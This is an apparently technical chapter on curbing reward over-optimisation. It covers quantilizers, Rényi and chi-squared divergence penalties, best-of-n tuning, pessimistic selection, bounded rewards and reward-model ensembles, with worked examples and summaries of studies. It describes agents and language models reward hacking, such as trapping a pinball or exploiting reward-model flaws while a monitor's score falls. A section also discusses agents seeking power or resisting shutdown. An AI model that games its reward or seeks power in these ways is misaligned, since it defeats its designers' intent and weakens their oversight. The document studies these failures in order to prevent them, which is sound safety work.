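If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster at most once in ten thousand. The disaster only has to be rare under the base policy, so the designer doesn't have to describe it or include it in the proxy reward.

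For every level t, the quantilizer is at least as likely to score above t as any other policy that limits every possible kind of harm to 1/q times the base level. Such a policy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because all the harm might come from that one action. Within this limit, the quantilizer puts as much probability as it can on the highest-scoring actions.

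### Why the scores need no mean

The quantilizer uses proxy rewards only to rank actions. Raising the highest score from a thousand to a billion therefore doesn't affect how it samples actions, and neither does a tail so heavy that the scores have no mean. The optimality argument also still holds, because it compares the probabilities that scores exceed each level rather than their averages.

The cap also blocks the exploit that defeats a KL penalty. The policy in the earlier example multiplied the probability of errors above one million by ten million, yet its KL divergence was only 0.00015 nats. This is possible because making a very rare response much more likely barely changes the KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make any response at most 100 times as likely, although its own KL divergence is much larger, at log 100, or 4.6 nats.

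The bound on expected harm requires the harm, but not the score, to have a finite mean under the base policy. With q = 0.1, the bound is ten times that mean. If the base policy's losses follow a Pareto distribution with index 0.8, their mean is infinite, so the bound is useless. The cap on probabilities still holds, so the designer can limit how often large losses occur. The chance of a loss above x is at most 10/x^0.8, so the median loss is at most about 42, compared with 2.4 under the base policy.

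### Choosing q

A cap on harm does not guarantee any benefit. Suppose a response's true utility V is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the reward model adds an independent error X with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1. To reach a score of u, a good response needs an error of at least u − 1 and a bad one needs an error of at least u + 1. For u of 2 or more, the fraction of responses that pass is

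q = ½ × (1/(u − 1)² + 1/(u + 1)²)

and their mean utility is 2u/(u² + 1). The next table shows the results, along with those for two other errors: a Pareto error with index 0.8 and a standard normal error.

| Top fraction kept | Mean utility, error index 2 | Mean utility, error index 0.8 | Mean utility, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 16% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
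| 1% | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | below 0.0001 | above 0.999 |

With normal error, a smaller q is always better. With index 2, the best q is 56 per cent, and stricter selection loses most of the benefit. This follows from the conditioning theorem in the previous chapter, because a smaller q means a higher required score. With index 0.8, the best q is 71 per cent, which gives a mean utility of 0.41. The quantilizer can therefore improve utility even when the average score is infinite, but only if the designer chooses q well.

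A designer can't find the best q from the scores alone, so someone has to judge the true quality of a sample of responses. If people rate 1,000 responses, only ten are in the top 1 per cent. The mean of those ten ratings has a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to reliably distinguish a mean utility of 0.2 from one of 0.6. A cautious designer could start with a large q and reduce it only while the measured quality clearly improves.

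### When copying or optimising guarantees more

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the quantilizer's worst case with those of two simpler agents. An *optimiser* takes the action with the highest proxy reward, and an *imitator* copies human demonstrations, which serve as the base policy. Carey assumes that the proxy reward exceeds true utility by at most k on average over the demonstrations, because teachers who leave something out of the reward should still show it in their behaviour. The worst case is the least favourable set of errors that meets this condition.

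| Limit on the proxy's errors | Agent with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimates by at most c, overestimates without limit | quantilizer | its average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Overestimates by at most c, underestimates without limit | optimiser or imitator | the larger of highest proxy reward − c and demonstrations' average proxy reward − k |
| No limit in either direction | imitator | demonstrations' average proxy reward − k |

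The first guarantee follows from the cap on harm. If the proxy never underestimates by more than c, then X + c is never negative, so we can treat it as the harm. Its average is at most k + c over the demonstrations, so it is at most (k + c)/q under the quantilizer. Subtracting the error X from the proxy reward gives the formula.

The third row shows how a quantilizer can fail when ordinary actions have large effects that cancel out. Suppose people take two actions equally often. The proxy underestimates the first by 1,000 and overestimates the second by 1,000, so its average error is zero. If the second action has the higher score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it every time and gets 1,000 less than the proxy predicts. MIRI lists this among the design's known weaknesses.

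These guarantees are too pessimistic to help much in choosing q. In the example with index 2, the error averages 2 and is never negative, so k = 2 and c = 0. At the best fraction, 56 per cent, the guaranteed utility is −0.4, but the actual utility is 0.8. The guarantee is negative for every q below 1, while imitation guarantees zero, so a designer who trusted only the worst case would never quantilize. With index 0.8, the average proxy reward and the average error are both infinite, so the formula is undefined. The cap on harm still applies if the designer measures harm by V, which is bounded, rather than by the size of the error.

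Carey also warns about agents that maximise a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. In a continuous action space, such an agent may settle on a single action, which has probability zero under the demonstrations, and then nothing limits the harm it can do.

### Three tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimiser could exploit.

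| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the designer wants | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | position to the right | reach the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | average forward lean | stay up and move forward | leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | a high score without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

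Carey ranked the demonstrated episodes by proxy reward and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5 and five random seeds per setting. The quantilizers got higher true reward than the optimisers in all three tasks. Imitation also avoids these exploits, so the imitator is the harder baseline to beat. A quantilizer clearly beat it only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Larger values of q brought little improvement there, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks.

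The theory predicted a different pattern, since quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task where the proxy never underestimates the true reward. Carey notes that the agents see only a sample of demonstrations and copy them imperfectly, so they may fall short of this guarantee. A shortage of data could be part of the explanation, as the top 1 per cent contains about 38 episodes in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball, where a smaller q did not clearly raise even the proxy reward.

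In Hopper, people who leaned forward more also tended to do better at the real task. The proxy was therefore informative within the range of human behaviour but misleading outside it, and a quantilizer should help most in such cases. The experiments did not vary how heavy-tailed the errors were, so they don't test the quantilizer's main advantage over a KL penalty.

### Corrupt rewards in a small world

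Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that sees false rewards in some states. For example, standing in the shower could short-circuit a robot's reward sensor. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It has no base policy of human behaviour.

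Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most m of the S states are corrupt. The analysis also assumes that good states are common. For every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ) × S states then pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ) × S). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/S), which gives a long-run regret per step of at most

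1 − (1 − √(m/S))²

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, this is 0.06. An agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions, because the corrupt states may be the ones with the highest observed rewards.

The experiment tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column is my calculation of the average true reward from picking among the goal and corrupt tiles with equal probability.

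| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Ordinary Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favors those with higher estimated values, did only slightly better, so randomness alone is not enough. The quantilizing agent usually did much better, but its results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because a single random draw determined where it stayed. All three thresholds allow the same tiles, so the low scores with one goal tile suggest that the agent in the experiment did not choose among them with equal probability.

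In most environments an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among whole policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing randomly from the highest-scoring policies may then fail, because many different routes can pass through the same corrupt state. They propose choosing among policies that get their rewards from different states, but this requires estimating the value of every policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

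### Where the trusted behaviour comes from

The cap on harm depends on how safe the base policy is. If the base policy causes serious harm in 1 per cent of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause it every time.

A few thousand demonstrations can't show that a disaster is extremely rare. If none of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations had contained one, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate would still be about one in 1,280. With q = 0.01, that allows a disaster in up to 7.8 per cent of the quantilizer's episodes. To lower that limit to one episode in ten thousand, the designer would need about three million demonstrations without a disaster, or some other reason to believe that people almost never cause one. A network trained to copy people can also make mistakes that no person would make, and the quantilizer may select those mistakes if they score highly.

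### Long sequences of actions

An agent that quantilizes each step separately can drift far from the base policy. With q = 0.5, it can make a particular sequence of 20 actions about a million (2^20) times as likely as the base policy does. Ranking whole sequences instead makes any sequence at most twice as likely, but selects less strongly.

Suppose an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base policy picks both uniformly at random, for an average score of 1. Sampling each number separately from its top eighth (q = 1/8) raises the average to 1.875, but can make a particular pair 64 times as likely as it was under the base policy. Sampling from the top eighth of pairs instead makes no pair more than 8 times as likely, and the average score is 1.67.

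If the total harm in such separate games is the sum of the harm done in each, quantilizing them one by one still raises it by a factor of at most 1/q. But harm can also come from the pattern of actions across games. A trading agent that buys or sells one share each minute might do no damage with any single trade, while a million trades together could encode a harmful computer program. A base policy that trades at random would almost never produce that sequence, but an agent that quantilizes each trade could.

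One compromise is to limit how much more time the agent spends in each state than the base policy does. For small environments with known transition probabilities, an algorithm can find the best policy within this limit in a reasonable time. The limit protects only against harm that adds up over the states visited.

### Seeking power

A quantilizer might still gather resources or resist being switched off, since these help with many goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In their Pac-Man example, the player can turn left and die, or turn right and later reach either a cherry or an apple. Any three utilities can be assigned to these three outcomes in different orders. At least twice as many orders make a quantilizer more likely to survive than die as do the opposite, because survival allows two outcomes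 and death only one.

The proof assumes a base policy that chooses uniformly among outcomes, so if most outcomes require power, the base policy already seeks it most of the time. A base policy modelled on people may seek power less often. If it seizes control of a computer network once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand, whatever its utility function. MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that an agent with modest aims might build a maximiser to achieve them. If the base policy hardly ever builds one, the quantilizer will rarely build one either.

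This reply doesn't cover ordinary ways of gaining power. People often seek money and influence, and a quantilizer that copies them can do so more often than they do. The danger depends on how much harm this behaviour causes when the agent does it, and a capable agent may do far more with the same strategy than the people it learned from.

### Lost capability

The cap limits benefits as well as harm. If one trusted research plan in a billion leads to a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 follows such a plan at most once in ten million tries. Setting q to one in a billion could make the cure likely, but it would also allow a disaster with a base rate of one in a million to happen every time. When the extreme returns are real, a quantilizer therefore misses most of the value an ideal maximiser could obtain.

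Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizing would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and does not expect the added safety to be worth this loss. It also notes that most methods of limiting optimisation remain untested in frontier systems, so nobody has measured the loss there. As a partial remedy, Taylor suggested limiting the agent's impact only in a chosen domain and letting it act more freely elsewhere.

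### Building one

For moderate values of q, a quantilizer is easy to build. The agent draws n actions from the base policy, keeps the k with the highest proxy rewards, and picks one of those at random. An action with base probability p appears n × p times on average among the draws, and each copy the agent keeps has a 1/k chance of being picked. The action therefore becomes at most n/k times as likely, so the guarantee holds exactly with q = k/n. Best-of-n is the case k = 1, where an action becomes at most n times as likely.

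A language model can generate the draws and a reward model can rank them, but direct tests of quantilizers on language models are hard to find. The closest work is on best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses how best-of-n exploits errors in the proxy reward. It represents each output by its quantile under the base policy, the same ranking that a quantilizer uses.

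When q is very small, sampling takes too much computation. At q = one in a million, the agent needs at least a million draws for each decision. It could search for high-scoring actions instead, but a search doesn't preserve the base policy's relative probabilities, which the guarantee requires. Training a network to act as a quantilizer is also difficult, because the guarantee covers every possible harm and the designer has no list of harms to train against. One proposal is to train a second network to detect kinds of harm that are much more common under the agent than under the base policy, and to penalise the agent for them. This would protect only against harms that the second network can be trained to detect.

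## Stronger divergence penalties, limits on best-of-n and bounded rewards

Some methods that are easier to train than a quantilizer limit the same probability ratios less strictly. Others change the scores before the agent optimises them.

### Penalising large probability ratios

Let w be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence averages log w, and the logarithm makes a huge ratio on a very rare response look small. For orders ρ (rho) above 1, the *Rényi divergence* uses a power of w instead:

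D_ρ = (1/(ρ − 1)) × log(average of w^ρ under the base policy)

The Rényi divergence of order ρ approaches the KL divergence as ρ falls towards 1. As ρ grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio w, which a quantilizer caps. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where the *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy.

The policy that defeated the KL penalty raised the probability of errors above one million from 10^−12 to 10^−5, with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. The probability ratio w for those errors is 10^7, so they add 10^−12 × (10^7)² = 100 to the average of w². The order-2 divergence is therefore log 101, or 4.6 nats, about 30,000 times the KL divergence.

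In their work on tail-aware bounds, Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest average proxy reward U under a limit on D_ρ. Its probability for a response y is proportional to

π₀(y) × (U(y) − t)₊^(1/(ρ−1))

where the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The threshold t takes whatever value makes the divergence equal the limit. (If the limit is loose enough for the agent to use only responses with the maximum score, it does that instead.) Under a KL penalty, the factor after π₀(y) would be e^(U/β). The table compares the factors for two scores, with β = 10 for KL and t = 0 for the other rows.

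| Divergence | Factor for a score of 1,000, relative to a score of 10 |
|---|---|
| KL | about 10^43 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 10,000 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 100 |
| Rényi, order 3 | 10 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.7 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 1 |

In the last row every response above the threshold gets the same factor, so the policy is a quantilizer.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the average proxy reward can rise. For sub-Weibull rewards with tail parameter θ, the increase over the base policy is at most

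C × (2^(1/θ) × (D_ρ + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the spread of the rewards and c depends only on ρ and θ. A fixed limit on D_ρ therefore rules out unlimited gains in proxy reward, which a KL limit does not do when θ is below 1. The bound is loose for small departures. With θ = 1/2 and order 2, it allows an increase of at least 8.9 × C even for a policy identical to the base policy. It also says nothing directly about true utility, and it doesn't cover power-law tails, which are not sub-Weibull.

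### Which tails each order can handle

Hölder's inequality shows what happens with power laws. The average of U under the new policy equals the average of w × U under the base policy, which is at most

(average of w^ρ)^(1/ρ) × (average of |U|^s)^(1/s), with s = ρ/(ρ − 1)

A limit on D_ρ keeps the first factor finite. The second factor is finite only if U has a finite moment of order s under the base policy. Zhang and colleagues place the same condition on their formula for the optimal policy. The value of s is 2 for a divergence of order 2, 1.5 for order 3, and 1.1 for order 11. At order 2, subtracting the means first gives a simpler bound, in which the proxy reward rises by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy.

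If the required moment is infinite, a policy can again exploit the tail despite a divergence limit. Suppose the proxy reward has a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, and so an infinite variance. Raising the probability of a score above t from 1/t^1.5 to 10/t adds at least 10 to the mean, but the χ² divergence is only about 100/√t, which is 0.1 at t = one million and 0.001 at t = ten billion. Because this divergence approaches zero as t grows, an order-2 limit doesn't prevent the change. The order-4 Rényi divergence for the same change is 5.4 nats at t = one million and 6.9 at t = ten billion.

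If the proxy reward has a Pareto tail with index a, the divergence penalty needs an order above a/(a − 1), which grows without limit as a approaches 1. When the index is 1 or less, no order helps, because the base policy's average proxy reward is already infinite. Any policy that follows the base policy even 1 per cent of the time also has an infinite average, so the objective cannot rank these policies.

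High orders also penalise real discoveries, which is a drawback of choosing a very high order to be safe when the tail index is uncertain. Suppose one response in a billion is excellent, and the agent learns to give it 10 per cent of the time. The penalty for this change is about 1.8 nats under KL and 16 nats at order 2.

### A limit is safer than a penalty

The reward bound above holds for a fixed limit on the divergence. In training, developers often subtract β × D_ρ from the average reward instead, and this can fail even when every moment is finite.

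Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability e^(−√t), and the agent gives only responses from the top-scoring fraction e^(−L) of the base policy's responses. Its Rényi divergence from the base policy is L at every order, and its average reward rises by L² + 2L. If the penalty is β = 10 times the divergence, the net gain is L² − 8L. This is negative until L reaches 8, where the agent keeps only about the top 1 in 3,000 responses, and then it grows without limit. The penalty still prevents huge gains from almost no divergence, but it doesn't stop the agent from moving very far from the base policy.

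Penalising χ² without the logarithm avoids this problem when the proxy reward has finite variance under the base policy. If s is its standard deviation under that policy, the net gain is at most s√χ² − βχ², which never exceeds s²/(4β).

### Training with manufactured heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 in the training experiment whose KL results were described earlier. They first fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on example dialogues, then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A 0.5-billion-parameter model provided the proxy reward. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model scored the responses to 128 held-out prompts.

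The stronger model's score collapsed only under the KL penalty. Under every Rényi penalty, it typically rose and then levelled off, and higher proxy rewards were still associated with higher scores. Adding Weibull-distributed noise to the rewards, instead of raising them to a power, gave the same pattern.

The researchers deliberately created these tails and describe ordinary reward-model scores as approximately light-tailed. If the original scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the transformed scores are sub-Weibull with θ between 1/5 and 1/3, so the experiment doesn't test missing moments. The "gold" score also comes from a reward model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

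The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. The researchers kept β at 1 throughout, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so higher orders also impose a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might have prevented some of the collapse. GRPO further complicates the comparison because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which already limits the influence of any single score.

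In a second experiment, the extreme scores came from flaws in a recent reward model, not from a transformation. The trained policy, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to exploit those flaws while a separate reward model monitored its output. Under the KL penalty, the exploited model's score kept rising while the monitor's score rose and then fell. Under the penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose together and levelled off, and extreme rewards were less common, especially at order 4. This is better evidence that the problem can arise without manufactured tails, although the researchers looked for such flaws and ordinary training might not find them.

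### Best-of-n and the choice of n

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so its Rényi divergence is below log n at every order. Zhang and colleagues show that its average proxy reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ) when the scores are sub-Weibull. Like a quantilizer, best-of-n needs only the ranking of the scores.

True quality can still fall as n grows. Suppose a response's quality equals its percentile in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 per cent have zero quality. The selected response's average quality is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

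| n | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.006 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n by calibration. The designer collects responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which average true quality stops rising, which is 4 in the example. The method relies on a theorem that average quality has at most one peak or trough as n changes.

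The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it also requires quality to change direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. Suppose responses between the 50th and 60th percentiles of proxy rank, and those in the top 0.1 per cent, have quality 1 and all others have quality 0. Average quality is 0.10 at n = 1, 0.11 at n = 2, 0.015 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would choose n = 2.

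HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λU). A third option, *best-of-Poisson*, draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score.

In a test on 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers reversed the relation between proxy and true scores for only the top responses. When they did this for the top 5 per cent, tuned soft best-of-n had an average true reward about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, AlpacaRM, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where AlpacaRM's score rose and then fell, tuning found settings near the peak. Where the small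 model always disagreed with AlpacaRM, leaving the base policy unchanged worked best.

These gains require true scores, especially for the top-ranked responses, where such scores are scarcest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the calibration of the tail to warn of reward hacking in best-of-n. It presents this diagnostic as a pre-deployment audit that also requires independent verification of the truth, and cautions that the same diagnostic could help someone optimise against a weak reward model.

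### Selecting pessimistically

Even the best n may leave quality well below what a better selection rule could achieve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare selection rules by their regret, the true reward they lose relative to a good target policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R and that the reward model's error has a root mean square of ε under the base policy. Let K be 1 + χ² for the target policy, so a large K means that the base policy rarely produces the target's responses. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

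R × K/n + ε√n

More draws reduce the first term because the sample is more likely to contain a good response. They increase the second because the agent has more errors to choose from. The factor √n comes from Hölder's inequality at order 2, because no ratio exceeds n and so the average of w² is at most n.

With R = 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about n = 160, where it equals 0.19. At n = 10,000 it is 1, the largest regret possible. Huang and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, again ignoring logarithms. On some problems the regret grows like ε√n, and no choice of n makes it shrink faster than ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves.

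Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, samples from the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty. It draws N responses and finds the threshold t for which the average of (U − t)₊/β is 1. It then accepts each response in turn with probability proportional to (U − t)₊ and returns the first it accepts. When β is well chosen, the regret is at most about ε√K, which is 0.03 in the example. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor on every problem. Increasing N beyond what the method requires doesn't weaken the guarantee.

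Suppose 9,999 responses score 0 and one scores 1,000. Best-of-n always picks the outlier, while the pessimistic rule with β = 2 has a threshold of t = −1.9 and picks it 5 per cent of the time. But if the outlier scores 20,000 or more, the threshold is at least 0 and the rule always picks it. The guarantee assumes a known maximum score, and the number of draws it requires grows in proportion to that maximum divided by β.

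Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. The table shows the relative change in accuracy over the base policy, Mistral-7B, with 8,192 draws. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
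| Gemma-based | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-based | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ARMO | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

Pessimism prevented a large loss with the smallest reward model but gave up some accuracy with the largest. Across all the tests, many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues chose its β for each task but kept n fixed. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well, as their theory predicts when every answer is simply right or wrong. On such tasks, a designer who can tune n therefore gains little from the more complicated rule, whose advantage is that a badly chosen n does less damage.

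### Bounding the reward itself

A designer can also compress the scores before training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the reward model's score r with

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. In practice it averages this over several reference responses. The result lies between 0 and 1, changes fastest when the two scores are equal, and has a natural meaning: it is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

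Bounding the reward makes the KL penalty effective again. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the optimal policy makes no response more than e^(B/β) times as likely as the base policy does. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000. The limit holds for any tail index, even when the original score has no mean, because the bounded score always has one.

As with clipping, the agent maximises a different quantity. One strategy might always beat the reference by 1 point, while another beats it by 1,000 points half the time and loses by 1 point otherwise. Their average bounded rewards are 0.73 and 0.63, so the agent prefers the first, which is a serious mistake if the 1,000-point gain is real.

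The bound also weakens the optimal policy's preferences among the best responses. With β = 0.1, the policy favours a response 5 points above the reference by a factor of 139 over one equal to the reference, but it favours a response 10 points above by only 7 per cent over one 5 points above.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested bounds on the rewards used to steer a model while it writes, without retraining it. One such steering method, ARGS, scores candidate next tokens with a reward model. When they increased the weight on an unbounded reward, the reward model's scores for Qwen3-8B rose, but GPT-4 rated the steered responses as equal to or better than the base model's less than 40 per cent of the time. Capping each token's reward at 2 or 5 lowered the reward model's scores and improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher weights. With the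 cap at 2, they saw no reward hacking at any weight tested.

A hard cap gives the same reward to every response that scores above it. Wang and colleagues compared this cap with sigmoid curves centred either on the average reward or on a threshold set for each prompt. The table gives average reward-model scores for ARGS and for controlled decoding, a method that learns to predict the final reward from unfinished text.

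| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Unchanged | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Hard cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid around the average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid around the calculated threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

In controlled decoding, the hard cap removed almost all of the improvement. These scores come from the same reward model used for steering, so exploitation remains possible. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated responses steered with the calculated threshold as equal to or better than those steered with the unchanged reward 67 per cent of the time, averaged over all settings. That figure includes ties, so the share of outright wins is lower.

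When scores are heavy-tailed, an outlier can raise the calculated threshold above every ordinary response, because the threshold equals the average reward that the agent would achieve with it. Suppose e^(B/β) is 100 and the method samples ten responses, nine scoring from 1 to 9 and one scoring 1,000. The threshold is then about 918, and the nine ordinary responses all get a reward of practically zero. Wang and colleagues found that normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 barely affected their results, but such noise almost never produces an outlier this extreme. Centring the curve on a reference response or a median would avoid the problem.

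### Combining several reward models

Averaging several reward models can cancel some of their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially when their members differ before reward training. But averaging does not remove errors that the members share, and an optimiser can still exploit them.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) includes a calculation of how much shared errors limit the gain from combining models. If each model's evidence for the correct one of two answers is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, one model is right 69 per cent of the time, and ten independent models together are right 94 per cent of the time. If the models' evidence has a correlation of 0.5, ten models together are right only 75 per cent of the time, and adding more models cannot raise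 this above 76 per cent.

The paper also fits a weight for each member using 200 problems with known answers, and tests the weighted scores on GSM8K with four small language models as judges. When the weakest of the four wrote the candidate solutions, picking the one with the highest weighted score gave 62.8 per cent accuracy, against 59.4 per cent for the best unweighted version of best-of-n. When the strongest wrote them, accuracy was 84.3 per cent with weights and 84.5 per cent without.

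If errors are heavy-tailed, taking the median of an ensemble's scores is safer than averaging them. Suppose five reward models each overrate a given response enormously with probability 1 in 1,000, independently. The average is then badly wrong for about 1 response in 200, but the median is badly wrong for only about 1 in 100 million, because three models must fail on the same response. If all five share the same flaw, both are wrong for 1 response in 1,000.
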